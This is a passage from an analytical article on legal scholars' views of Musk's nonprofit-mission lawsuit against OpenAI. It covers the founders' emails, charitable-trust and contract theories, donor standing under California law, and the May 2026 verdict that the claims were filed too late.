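# Legal scholars on Marc Toberoff's nonprofit-mission case against OpenAI

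## The lawsuit, Toberoff's theory and how the case ended

Elon Musk filed *Musk v. Altman* in August 2024 in the federal district court for Northern California. He sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the people with whom he founded it in 2015. Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years as a nonprofit. He accuses Altman and Brockman of taking money meant for a charity and turning it into a profit-making business. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer known until then mainly for copyright fights with film studios and comic-book publishers, brought the case for him.

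Scholars of nonprofit, contract and corporate law have argued about Musk's claims since he first went to court. They disagree about whether anyone made him a binding promise, whether a donor who now owns a rival AI company may enforce such a promise, and whether enforcement belongs to state officials instead. On May 18, 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended the main part of the case without resolving these questions.

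### The legal ideas behind the dispute

Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors, can receive the profits, and can sue if the directors help themselves to the firm's money. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may charge for its services, pay good salaries and end the year with a surplus, but it may not hand that surplus to the people who run it, and its directors must pursue the purpose written in its charter. With no owners to watch the directors, that job traditionally falls to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI, Delaware's because it has its charter there and California's because it has its headquarters there.

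A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property only for the charitable purpose the donor gave it for. The duty is clear when a donor gives a hospital a million dollars and states in writing that it is for a cancer ward. The hospital may not spend that money on a car park. Gifts to an organization with a broad mission are harder to judge, because the donor may have given the money for a specific purpose or simply to support the organization.

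A plaintiff must have standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court, and the two sides disputed whether Musk had it. The plaintiff must also file before the deadline set by the statute of limitations, or the claim fails whatever its merits. For breach of charitable trust, the period in this case was three years, and its start date decided the case. That date can depend on when the plaintiff learned, or should have learned, of the wrong.

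### How OpenAI changed its structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By 2017 its founders disagreed about how to raise the billions of dollars they thought they needed, and whether Musk would control any for-profit company created to raise them. Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns. Microsoft later invested $13 billion, including $10 billion in 2023.

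OpenAI later planned to loosen the nonprofit's control, then partly retreated. On May 5, 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside profit. Musk's lawyers dismissed this as a "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. The change, usually called the recapitalization, went through in October 2025, after the two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft holds 27%, and other investors and employees hold the remaining 47%, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. That article describes the result as foundation control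 "in form" over what is in practice a profit-seeking enterprise. The two boards differ by only one person, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

### Two complaints with different lawyers

Musk sued twice, and commentary on the case often runs the two suits together.

Musk filed the first complaint in a California state court in San Francisco on February 29, 2024, with Morgan Chu of Irell & Manella as lead counsel. Its central claim was for breach of contract, based on what Musk called the Founding Agreement, an understanding he says he reached with Altman and Brockman in 2015. He pieced the agreement together from messages and OpenAI's incorporation papers. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 without explanation (Fortune, 2025).

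Toberoff filed the second complaint in federal court on August 5, 2024. It alleged much the same facts but used different legal theories, and the case was eventually decided on charitable trust instead of contract. A contract claim requires an agreement with terms definite enough for a court to enforce, whereas a charitable-trust claim requires a gift with a purpose attached, which a donor can show without proving a full bargain. Much of the best-known scholarly criticism dates from the weeks after the first filing and addresses Chu's contract complaint. The objection that the founders never signed a contract is nearly fatal to that complaint. It is less damaging to Toberoff's, but it still matters because his theory also starts from something the founders promised.

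### Toberoff's theory

Toberoff's theory is that Musk gave OpenAI money because its founders promised him it would be a nonprofit developing AI for the public's benefit. Under this theory, the money and what OpenAI built with it had to serve that purpose. Altman and Brockman allegedly violated that obligation by moving the nonprofit's technology and staff into a commercial company, which made them and other insiders rich. In a March 2025 statement carried by Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Toberoff said Altman took Musk's contributions "knowing full well they had to be used for the public's benefit".

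Steven Molo of MoloLamken led Musk's case at trial, with Toberoff still listed as co-counsel. To prove the promise, Musk's side relied mostly on messages that he and Altman exchanged in 2015. To prove the enrichment, it pointed to Brockman's and Altman's holdings. Brockman held a $30 billion stake in the for-profit, and Altman had more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras that later signed large deals with OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Molo compared the for-profit to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

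OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, and that OpenAI had spent the money years before he sued. They also denied that anyone had stripped the charity, since its stake in the business was by then worth roughly $200 billion. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a rich charity could still have breached the trust if the money was bound to a purpose. But the size of the stake does make it hard to compare the charity to an emptied museum.

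Earlier accounts put Musk's donations at $44 million, the total he alleged for 2016 to 2020. Coverage of the January 2026 ruling and of the trial gives $38 million. The trial reports do not itemize the difference. Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017, but he wrote in 2018 that he would keep paying OpenAI's rent. Part of the difference may therefore depend on what counts as a donation, but this is a guess.

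### From 26 claims to two

Besides the charity claims, Toberoff's original complaint accused the defendants of racketeering, under a statute that Congress wrote to fight organized crime but that private plaintiffs can also use. In late 2024 Musk expanded the complaint to 26 claims, including antitrust claims, and added Microsoft as a defendant and his own AI company, xAI, as a co-plaintiff.

Musk also asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, ruling that Musk "has not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", as Fortune (2025) reported. She offered an early trial instead, and Toberoff accepted. Refusing the injunction did not dismiss Musk's underlying claims. Some coverage said three of his four claims had been dismissed, but those four were only the grounds for his injunction request.

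In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let fraud and unjust enrichment go forward. In August she dismissed three more claims, this time with prejudice, so Musk could not plead them again. Two of these were the racketeering claims, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). She put the antitrust claims on hold so that the dispute over the nonprofit could go first.

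In the same August order, she let OpenAI pursue its own claims. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of running a campaign of press attacks, "harassing legal claims" and a "sham bid" for its assets to help a competitor. The bid was an offer of about $97 billion that a Musk-led investor group had made that February.

OpenAI made a last attempt to avoid trial by asking for summary judgment, a ruling without a jury on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. At a hearing on January 7, 2026, the judge said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, as Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters. Her written order the following week sent the case to a jury and trimmed some of the claims against Microsoft, according to Atkins (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft Must Face Musk Fraud Fight In April Trial*.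 Her remark at the hearing is the most favourable thing the court said about the founders' promises, but it concerned whether a jury should hear the evidence, and she made no finding that the promises bound anyone.

Three days before the trial opened, Musk dropped his fraud claims with the judge's agreement, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). Two claims remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. A claim against Microsoft for aiding and abetting the breach also remained, which is why some accounts say that three claims went to trial.

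### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27 and ran for three weeks, with more than 20 witnesses. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about the dangers of AI, telling them that a court might one day try that question but "that is not this trial".

The verdict form had eight questions, beginning with those about timing. To win on timing, Musk had to have learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, three years before Toberoff filed, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Musk said that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which he said removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm had existed publicly since 2019. The judge had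 twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial, holding each time that the conflicting timelines raised a dispute of fact for the jury, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. They therefore did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him. Reports differ on how the claim against Microsoft failed. Local News Matters reports that it failed along with the main claim, while the Daily Journal reports that the jury found it was also too late.

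The jury was advisory, so the decision was legally the judge's. She adopted its finding and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying that a short written ruling would follow. There was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", she said, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss it on the spot". A second phase, on remedies, had already begun that morning. An hour into it, the clerk interrupted to announce that the jury had a verdict, while Musk's expert was explaining how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

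Both sides then claimed more than the verdict established. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which could be true whether or not his claims had merit. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the finding was "substantive" and that the jury had judged Musk's accounts to be stories. He was partly right, since the jury did weigh evidence about what Musk knew and when, and did not believe his timeline. But it made no finding that OpenAI had kept to its mission. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, but the jury made no finding of theft either.

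### The appeal and the claims that remain

When asked for his reaction outside the courthouse, Toberoff said only "Appeal", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Lawsuit Gets Tossed In Under 2 Hours*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Molo said there were strong grounds to do so.

An appeal faces two difficulties. First, a losing party in federal court must normally wait to appeal until the trial judge has disposed of every claim, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still open. Molo said he expected to ask for permission to appeal without waiting for them. Second, appeals courts look at questions of law afresh but overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only when it is clearly wrong, and the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers herself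 suggested this would make an appeal hard. Musk's better chance is probably to argue that she gave the jury the wrong legal test for when the time limit for suing begins to run.

Swift and Wilts (2026) report in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that in July 2026 Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider the lawsuit's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. They doubt that those claims will get far with a judge who has been sceptical of them. As of early December 2026, it was still unconfirmed whether Musk had filed his notice of appeal on the charity claims.

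## Whether the founders' exchanges created a binding promise

The founders never signed a document setting out what Musk calls the Founding Agreement. To win his contract claim, Musk had to show that the founders reached an agreement, that its terms were definite enough for a court to apply, that it still bound OpenAI once donations no longer covered its costs, and that OpenAI broke it. Scholars challenged all four points. His charitable-trust claim did not require a bargain, but he would still have had to prove that he gave his money for a particular purpose.

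### The messages and the certificate

In June 2015 Altman emailed Musk his plans for OpenAI, which included making it a nonprofit "for the good of the world". Musk answered, "Agree on all." OpenAI incorporated that December. Its certificate of incorporation, which creates the corporation and fixes its purposes, limits OpenAI to charitable and educational ends and rules out "the private gain of any person". The wording on openness is weaker, stating that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when ...".

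The most important exchange for Musk's case came in September 2017, while the founders were arguing over how to raise more money. Musk told the others to do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He wrote that he would stop funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Judge Gonzalez Rogers set out these messages in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) and found that apart from the emails "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists".

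In November 2017 Brockman, one of the other founders, wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote in the notes, which Musk's side obtained during the lawsuit, that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. But Musk had been considering commercial structures too, and had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". The judge describes both the notes and the Tesla proposal in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw.

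### Whether there was an agreement

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted the claim the day after Musk first sued. He said it is unusual to sue on oral promises at the beginning of a relationship, as Zahn reported in *Elon Musk sues OpenAI. Some legal experts cast doubt on the case* (2024). Investors and company leaders normally put such deals in writing, with concrete terms.

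Toberoff's complaint partly answers Hoffman because it relies on written messages. The contract count, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Musk Claims OpenAI Violated Original Partnership Deal* (2024), alleges that Altman and Musk made a binding agreement in "a series of express written correspondence in 2015". Under the alleged agreement, Musk would contribute money and advice and use his reputation to recruit scientists. In exchange, Altman promised that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AI for humanity's benefit and that its technology would be largely open source, "subject only to genuine safety considerations". Such an exchange is usual in a contract. But the safety exception is much narrower than the certificate's "when applicable", and it does not appear in any of the messages the judge quoted.

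Several emails can together form a contract, so Musk's claim could succeed without a single signed document. His bigger problem was showing what the founders had agreed to. James Denaro, a practising technology lawyer, told VentureBeat in March 2024 that Musk had taken "a generalized consensus" among the founders and called it an agreement. Denaro asked what exactly any such agreement required them to do.

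Larry Hamermesh, a retired University of Pennsylvania professor and an expert in Delaware corporate law, was more favourable to Musk. In Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024), he said that Musk is a party to the founding agreement and may therefore sue if the others strayed from it. His argument depends on the agreement existing, which the two sides disputed.

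Toberoff also pleaded two alternatives in Musk's *Complaint* (2024) in case the emails were not enough. One was an implied-in-fact contract, which a court infers from how people behaved instead of what they wrote. The other was unjust enrichment, which could apply if no enforceable agreement existed. When he amended the complaint that November, he moved the express contract claim from sixth place to first, as the caption of the *Verified First Amended Complaint* shows.

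Six months later, on May 1, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed the claim in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* and did not allow Musk to plead it again. An express contract is one "stated in words", and both sides accepted that no single document contained one. Musk argued that emails from 2015 to 2019 formed such a contract. "The Court disagrees", she wrote, without explaining whether the emails lacked a promise, definite terms or something else. Her ruling therefore supports the scholars' conclusion, but not any particular one of their reasons.

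The judge let the implied-in-fact claim continue because Musk had described conduct from which a court could infer an agreement. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, pointed out that a judge at this stage asks only whether the claims are plausible. The judge required Musk to choose between implied contract and unjust enrichment. He chose unjust enrichment in October 2025, which ended the implied contract claim without a finding on whether an agreement existed.

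### Whether the terms were definite

In a March 2024 article for ProMarket, Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that the central difficulty was that OpenAI's commitments were "open-ended". The article also carried the views of Dana Brakman Reiser, a specialist in nonprofit law. The certificate requires OpenAI's technology to benefit the public, but Altman could point to the free version of ChatGPT, which millions of people were using, as a public benefit. Nothing in the founding documents requires every activity to benefit the public directly, and a nonprofit may sell services to fund its work. Chander called the "when applicable" clause on open source a "loose commitment". OpenAI could also plausibly say that it had closed its most advanced models partly to keep them out of the wrong hands.

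Noah Feldman of Harvard Law School also objected that the terms were vague, in *Musk v. Altman* (2024), published in the New York Times newsletter DealBook. Feldman had advised Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which gives no obvious reason to expect him to favour OpenAI.

Andrew Stoltmann, a securities lawyer who teaches at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg that commitments like these are often "illusory promises", which courts generally do not enforce. An illusory promise sounds like a commitment but leaves the speaker free to do as he likes, as in "I will sell you my car if I feel like it." A corporation that "will seek to" share its technology "when applicable" keeps much of that freedom.

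These objections are strongest against the promises to share technology and benefit humanity. A promise to remain a nonprofit is easier to check. But the original corporation has always been a nonprofit and still exists as the OpenAI Foundation. Musk therefore needed the promise to mean that the valuable work would stay inside the nonprofit, or at least that no one would get rich from it. The certificate's ban on private gain helps him, but it does not obviously forbid a nonprofit from owning a business with outside investors. The emails do not settle how much outside investment would be too much.

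### Whether the promise lasted

Even a clear promise in 2015 might have covered only the early years. Denaro thought a court would struggle to enforce understandings that were "ambiguous in scope and in time". None of the messages quoted in the rulings contains a clause on how long the nonprofit structure had to last or what would happen if donations fell short.

In an interview for *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025), Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, asked whether Altman's 2017 reply created a valid claim or was only an illusory promise. She left the question open, but said that without a binding contract, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting, much as a parent cannot choose between social justice and investment banking for a grown child.

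The reply's wording looks more like an illusory promise, or no promise at all. Musk had asked for a firm commitment, but Altman only expressed enthusiasm for the structure, which he could later abandon without breaking his word. The context helps Musk more, because Altman was answering an ultimatum about money and Musk could reasonably have taken the answer as a yes. In her May 2025 ruling on the fraud claim, Gonzalez Rogers held that the statements Musk relied on were more than "puffery", the vague boasting that courts ignore.

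Brockman's notes are useful to both sides because they suggest that he knew Musk would treat an assurance as a commitment but did not want to give one. In January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit", which is a promise of effort.

Another problem is that most of Musk's money, which he gave at $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, arrived before Altman's reply. Under ordinary contract rules, a payment made before a promise does not count as given in exchange for it. The reply could still support a claim over what Musk paid afterwards, mainly just under $10 million in office rent after he left the board. The judge's total of $38 million includes this rent, so the rent does not explain the higher figure Musk alleged.

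### Whether OpenAI broke it, and what a court could order

Paul Barrett of New York University doubted that OpenAI had done anything unlawful when it added its for-profit arm in 2019. "I assume at the time OpenAI hired competent lawyers", he told Zahn. That assumption covers only part of the dispute, because a for-profit subsidiary can comply with corporate law even if the nonprofit breaks a separate promise to a donor.

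Barrett also spoke before much of the evidence was public. According to the order on FindLaw, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit arm. Investors would collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the remaining returns. Without a binding promise, these facts do not prove a breach, but they make the 2019 change look more drastic than a routine restructuring.

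Musk complained that he had paid to save the Amazon rainforest and got a lumber company. Brian Quinn of Boston College Law School argued that this would be fraud only if Altman was already planning the change when he took the money. A change of plan some years later might be morally questionable, Quinn said, but it would not be illegal. *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim* (Hetzner, 2024) reported his argument in October 2024, along with his expectation that the judge would throw the case out at the first opportunity, which she did not do. Brockman's notes of late 2017, in which he wrote that "maybe we should flip to a for profit", are at least evidence that he was considering a conversion by then. However, he wrote them after Musk had made most of his donations, so they do little to show that anyone planned a conversion when OpenAI began.

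Eric Talley of Columbia Law School doubted the remedies. Toberoff sought damages for breach of contract and specific performance, a court order requiring the other side to do what it promised. A court can easily calculate a refund of $38 million, but to order OpenAI to release its technology "when applicable," a judge would have to decide for each model whether openness applied. Vague terms therefore make it harder both to prove a breach and to write an order that the defendant can follow.

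### How a gift becomes a charitable trust

The August 2024 complaint had 15 counts, and Toberoff added a claim for breach of charitable trust in November. That claim avoids several of the objections above because it does not depend on an exchange of promises.

Under California law, a charitable trust requires a donor who intends to create it, property to put in it and a sufficiently specific charitable purpose. Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of trust law that California courts follow closely, a gift to a charity for its "general purposes" does not create a trust. A gift to a hospital to support medical research creates one, even though the hospital already does such research.

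Suppose a donor gives $5 million to a nonprofit AI lab, and the lab later moves its research into a company. What the donor can claim depends on what accompanied the money:

- **A signed gift agreement.** The agreement restricts the money to open-source research and sends it to another charity if the lab stops doing that work. The donor has a clear trust purpose and probably a contract too. This resembles a California case from 2005, in which a foundation endowed a chair in heart surgery at UCLA, on terms that sent the money to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the conditions.
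- **An email stating a condition.** The donor writes, "This is for open-source research, and only while the work stays in a nonprofit", and the lab takes the money. A contract is uncertain if nobody at the lab replied. The trust claim is much stronger, because the email shows what the donor intended, though the two sides may still argue about what "stays in a nonprofit" means.
- **No stated condition.** The donor admires the lab's mission and sends the money. This is a general gift, and the lab may spend it on anything its charter allows. The charter still restricts the lab, but the donor has attached no restriction of his own.

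Musk's position is somewhere between the email and the gift with no condition. His 2015 messages show that he agreed with a plan for a nonprofit. Most donors agree with a charity's plan, and if that were enough to restrict a gift, almost every gift would be restricted. His 2017 ultimatum states a condition, but on its face the condition is for giving more money. To apply it to his earlier gifts, he had to argue that it repeated an understanding from the start.

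Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax law specialist at Cardozo Law School, thought Musk's chances might have improved with the second suit, which offered a court many more grounds than the first. He told Hetzner that Musk would have "a very strong case" if he could produce the Founding Agreement, and would do better to present himself as a cofounder who had signed a binding document than as a donor. Musk had no such document. Calderón Gómez was speaking a month before Toberoff added the trust claim, which relied instead on Musk's position as a donor.

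### The "toss-up" ruling and the evidence on restrictions

The judge first considered the trust claim when she refused Musk's request for an injunction in March 2025. A plaintiff seeking an injunction must normally show that he is likely to win, that he faces harm a court could not repair later, that fairness between the parties favours him and that the order would serve the public interest.

Gonzalez Rogers called the chance of success "a toss-up". She found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's position that there was no evidence it had solicited Musk's donations on these terms. But she also cited evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, and she thought his bid for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

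She wrote that if a trust did exist, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She added that stopping a breach would also serve the public. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School told NBC Bay Area, in *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), that he took her to mean "there might well be a charitable trust". That is a fair reading of "toss-up", but her comments on fairness and the public interest don't make a trust more likely, because she was assuming that one existed.

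Musk later said in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before trial, that he had made his gifts on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that these terms only described its existing mission and that his donations were therefore general gifts. In January 2026 the judge rejected the argument that a donor's terms must go beyond the charity's mission, and left it to a jury to decide whether Musk had attached any terms.

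The paperwork does little to support Musk's account. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption did not mention any agreement with him. Some of the best evidence for Musk comes from an outsider, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. In early 2018, Scott heard about OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered in an email whether its big donors knew of them. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing". Scott was guessing at what the donors believed, and he may well have been right, but a belief that Musk never attached to his gifts would not have created a trust.

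## Whether a donor who owns a rival company may sue

Even if Musk attached terms to his gifts, he could enforce them only if he had standing, which charity law usually gives to other people. A donor who gives a museum $1 million cannot sue it for spending the money badly, even if it did, because the money stopped being hers when she gave it away.

### The rule against donor suits

CALI's casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* reprints a Connecticut decision that states the traditional rule. Under judge-made common law, a donor who had completed a gift could not sue to enforce it, whether the gift was outright or in trust.

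Normally only a fellow fiduciary or the attorney general may sue a nonprofit's directors for breaching their fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that they owe the organization. An unhappy donor therefore usually cannot sue as an unhappy shareholder can. In March 2024 Brakman Reiser applied this rule to Musk's first suit, which accused OpenAI's directors of such a breach. Musk had left the board in 2018, and she wrote that his claim might be right but that he was "surely the wrong person to bring it".

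She allowed one exception, for a donor whose gift agreement gives them a right to sue. But she argued that even this donor could not challenge how well the charity was following its overall mission, because a large gift does not make the donor "the arbiter of a nonprofit's purpose".

She would keep donors out of court to protect charities. If every contributor could sue, opponents of a controversial charity could drain its funds with nuisance suits. Competitors could use claims about directors' duties to extract value from a nonprofit in ways that hurt its mission. Charities would also find it harder to recruit dedicated, expert board members.

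Brian Quinn told Hetzner in October 2024 that when donors demand their money back or want the charity to use it differently, "all those cases fail." "Once the money is handed over, that's it," he said. Luís Calderón Gómez, who was more optimistic about Musk's chances, agreed that American law gives donors little recourse.

The rule gives a donor a good reason to plead a contract, because a party to a contract can sue on it whether or not he is also a donor. That probably helps explain why Musk's first complaint relied so heavily on the Founding Agreement. Once he no longer had the contract claims, he needed standing under charity law.

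### The exceptions in California law

California has written some exceptions into a statute, section 5142 of its Corporations Code. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, these people may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name
- an officer or director
- a person with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the trust's assets
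- the attorney general, or a relator, a private person whom the attorney general permits to sue

Musk was no longer an officer or director when he sued, and California had refused to make him a relator. If he had sued while on the board, he could have continued after leaving, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a director who sues under the section does not have to remain a director to continue the case (*Turner v. Victoria*, Justia).

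The remaining clause covers interests in the assets. One such interest is a reversionary interest, a right to get the property back if the charity breaks the terms. OpenAI (2025) said in its motion for summary judgment that Musk had told the court he had no such right. He had also given up his remaining contract claim.

Judges have also allowed suits by plaintiffs the statute does not name. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California let a minority of a charity's directors sue the majority. The court repeated an older rule that only someone with a "definite interest in the property", such as a trustee, beneficiary or holder of a reversionary interest, may object to how trustees use it. But it held that other responsible people could supplement the attorney general's work, and it mentioned the interest of donors who had directed their money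 to particular purposes. Both sides in Musk's case relied on *Holt*.

Musk's best precedent was a UCLA case about an endowed chair in heart surgery. The donor gave $1 million in 2000 under a signed agreement and sued three years later, alleging that UCLA had appointed an unqualified professor over the objections of the donor and the attorney general. UCLA replied that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, and the trial judge agreed.

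The appeals court reversed in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. Justice Vogel (2005) held that the agreement was a conditional contract, not a charitable trust. UCLA would lose the money if it broke the conditions, and the donor could sue to enforce them. Vogel added that the donor would have had standing even if the gift had created a trust, because the attorney general's power "does not in this type of case" exclude the donor.

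That addition helped Musk, but the court had already decided the case on the contract. It also read the agreement in the donor's favour, as a court must when a defendant tries to end a case on the complaint alone. Still, *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on standing in California charity cases, said the decision appeared to begin a move towards letting donors sue.

Other courts have read the UCLA decision narrowly. In *Horiike v. Humane Society* (2016), a federal district court in California held that a donor without a reversionary interest could not enforce a charitable trust, and that the UCLA decision had not changed this. OpenAI relied on *Horiike* and quoted a 2005 article by Iris Goodwin, who found that nearly all modern American authorities denied donors standing unless the gift document expressly reserved a right of return.

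In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by Philip Pinkert, who had put money in a donor-advised fund. The donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction, and the fund takes legal ownership of the gift and later passes the money to charities the donor recommends. Pinkert complained that excessive fees left him less to direct to charity. The court held that the fees had not taken away any right he had kept, so he lacked the personal injury that the US Constitution requires of anyone suing in federal court. Musk had also used donor-advised funds, so this case worried his side more than the UCLA decision comforted it.

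### What Gonzalez Rogers decided

Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated Musk's claims on OpenAI's behalf differently from his claim over his own gifts. Musk had brought three derivative claims, which seek a remedy for the organization rather than the person suing. She dismissed them for lack of standing, as OpenAI (2026) recounted in a filing. OpenAI's list of dismissed claims includes breach of fiduciary duty to OpenAI, self-dealing, and aiding and abetting the breach.

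In January 2026 the judge let the charitable-trust claim go to trial. Her order, published on FindLaw, gives several grounds for Musk's standing. The main one is that he was the settlor, the person who creates a trust. The 1959 edition of the Restatement said a settlor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust, but the edition that replaced this provision in 2012 says he can.

OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the change and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts follow the Restatement as it develops, without approving it phrase by phrase. She cited a 2022 decision that had used the new edition, but OpenAI pointed out that that decision concerned possible beneficiaries of a trust, not its settlor. Her reading is reasonable, but it extends the California cases beyond their facts.

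She also relied on the UCLA case, but her order makes it look more helpful than it is. The order quotes Vogel's reasoning about trusts as the basis for the decision, without mentioning that the court had first found a contract. She was right, however, to reject OpenAI's claim that the UCLA donor could sue because it had a right of reversion. Under the agreement, the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor.

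She then found, in a footnote, that Musk also had standing under section 5142. OpenAI had argued that the section covers only corporations chartered in California and that no court had applied it to one chartered elsewhere. She held that California law could apply because OpenAI had built up its assets and done most of its work there. Her finding under section 5142 is the least secure part of her ruling because she based it on Musk's "special interest and arguable quasi-contractual interest", and the statute lists neither. A quasi-contract is an obligation that a court imposes to prevent unfairness when the parties have no contract.

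OpenAI objected that Musk had never given it the money himself. Most of his $38 million went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and some went through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption. Under their terms, Musk no longer controlled the money. OpenAI therefore argued that the funds and YC.org, not Musk, were the settlors of any trust.

Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Pinkert* because Musk was suing the charity that received the money for breaking the terms attached to it, while Pinkert had sued his own fund over fees. Musk had also used his right to recommend OpenAI, and nobody could identify a time when an intermediary had refused to pass his money on. She wrote that shutting out donors who give through intermediaries would weaken the enforcement of "a large swath of charitable trusts".

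Her answer protects donors who use a common and convenient way of giving, but it does not fully explain how Musk could put conditions on money he had already given up unconditionally. If the funds imposed no terms when they paid OpenAI, he had to show that his own understanding with the founders still applied to the money. By contrast, when Musk gave Tesla cars, he named four employees who should receive them, and according to OpenAI those four did.

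### How far the rulings contradict the scholars

Brakman Reiser had argued that a donor could not sue OpenAI's leaders for failing in their duties to the organization, and the judge agreed, dismissing the derivative claims.

Quinn's version of the rule has less support, because courts let both the UCLA donor and Musk sue after they had given their money. But Vogel's decision only sent the UCLA case back to the trial court, and Musk lost at trial, so neither case shows that donors who are allowed to sue go on to win.

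The January order conflicts with Brakman Reiser on a narrower point, the enforcement of a charity's mission. The judge accepted that a donor's terms may match the charity's mission, so a donor who proves that he attached the mission to his gift could enforce something very close to it. Brakman Reiser thought that even a contractual right to sue should not allow this. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy raised the same worry in her closing argument, saying Musk was claiming "perpetual rights over OpenAI".

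The order did not establish that Musk had such rights. A person can be a settlor only if there is a trust, and Fortune had reported after the March 2025 order that Musk would lack standing without one. The jury never decided whether a trust existed.

No appellate court has decided whether Musk had standing. Even if his appeal goes ahead, the Ninth Circuit could uphold the result because he sued too late, without deciding whether California lets donors enforce charitable trusts. Only the California Supreme Court can settle that question of state law for good.

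### Whether OpenAI "solicited" Musk

Musk could also argue that his gifts were held in trust under section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, which requires a charity to use contributions for the declared purposes for which it sought them. If the section covered his gifts, he could rely on the purposes OpenAI had announced when it asked for money, and would have less need to prove that he had set his own terms.

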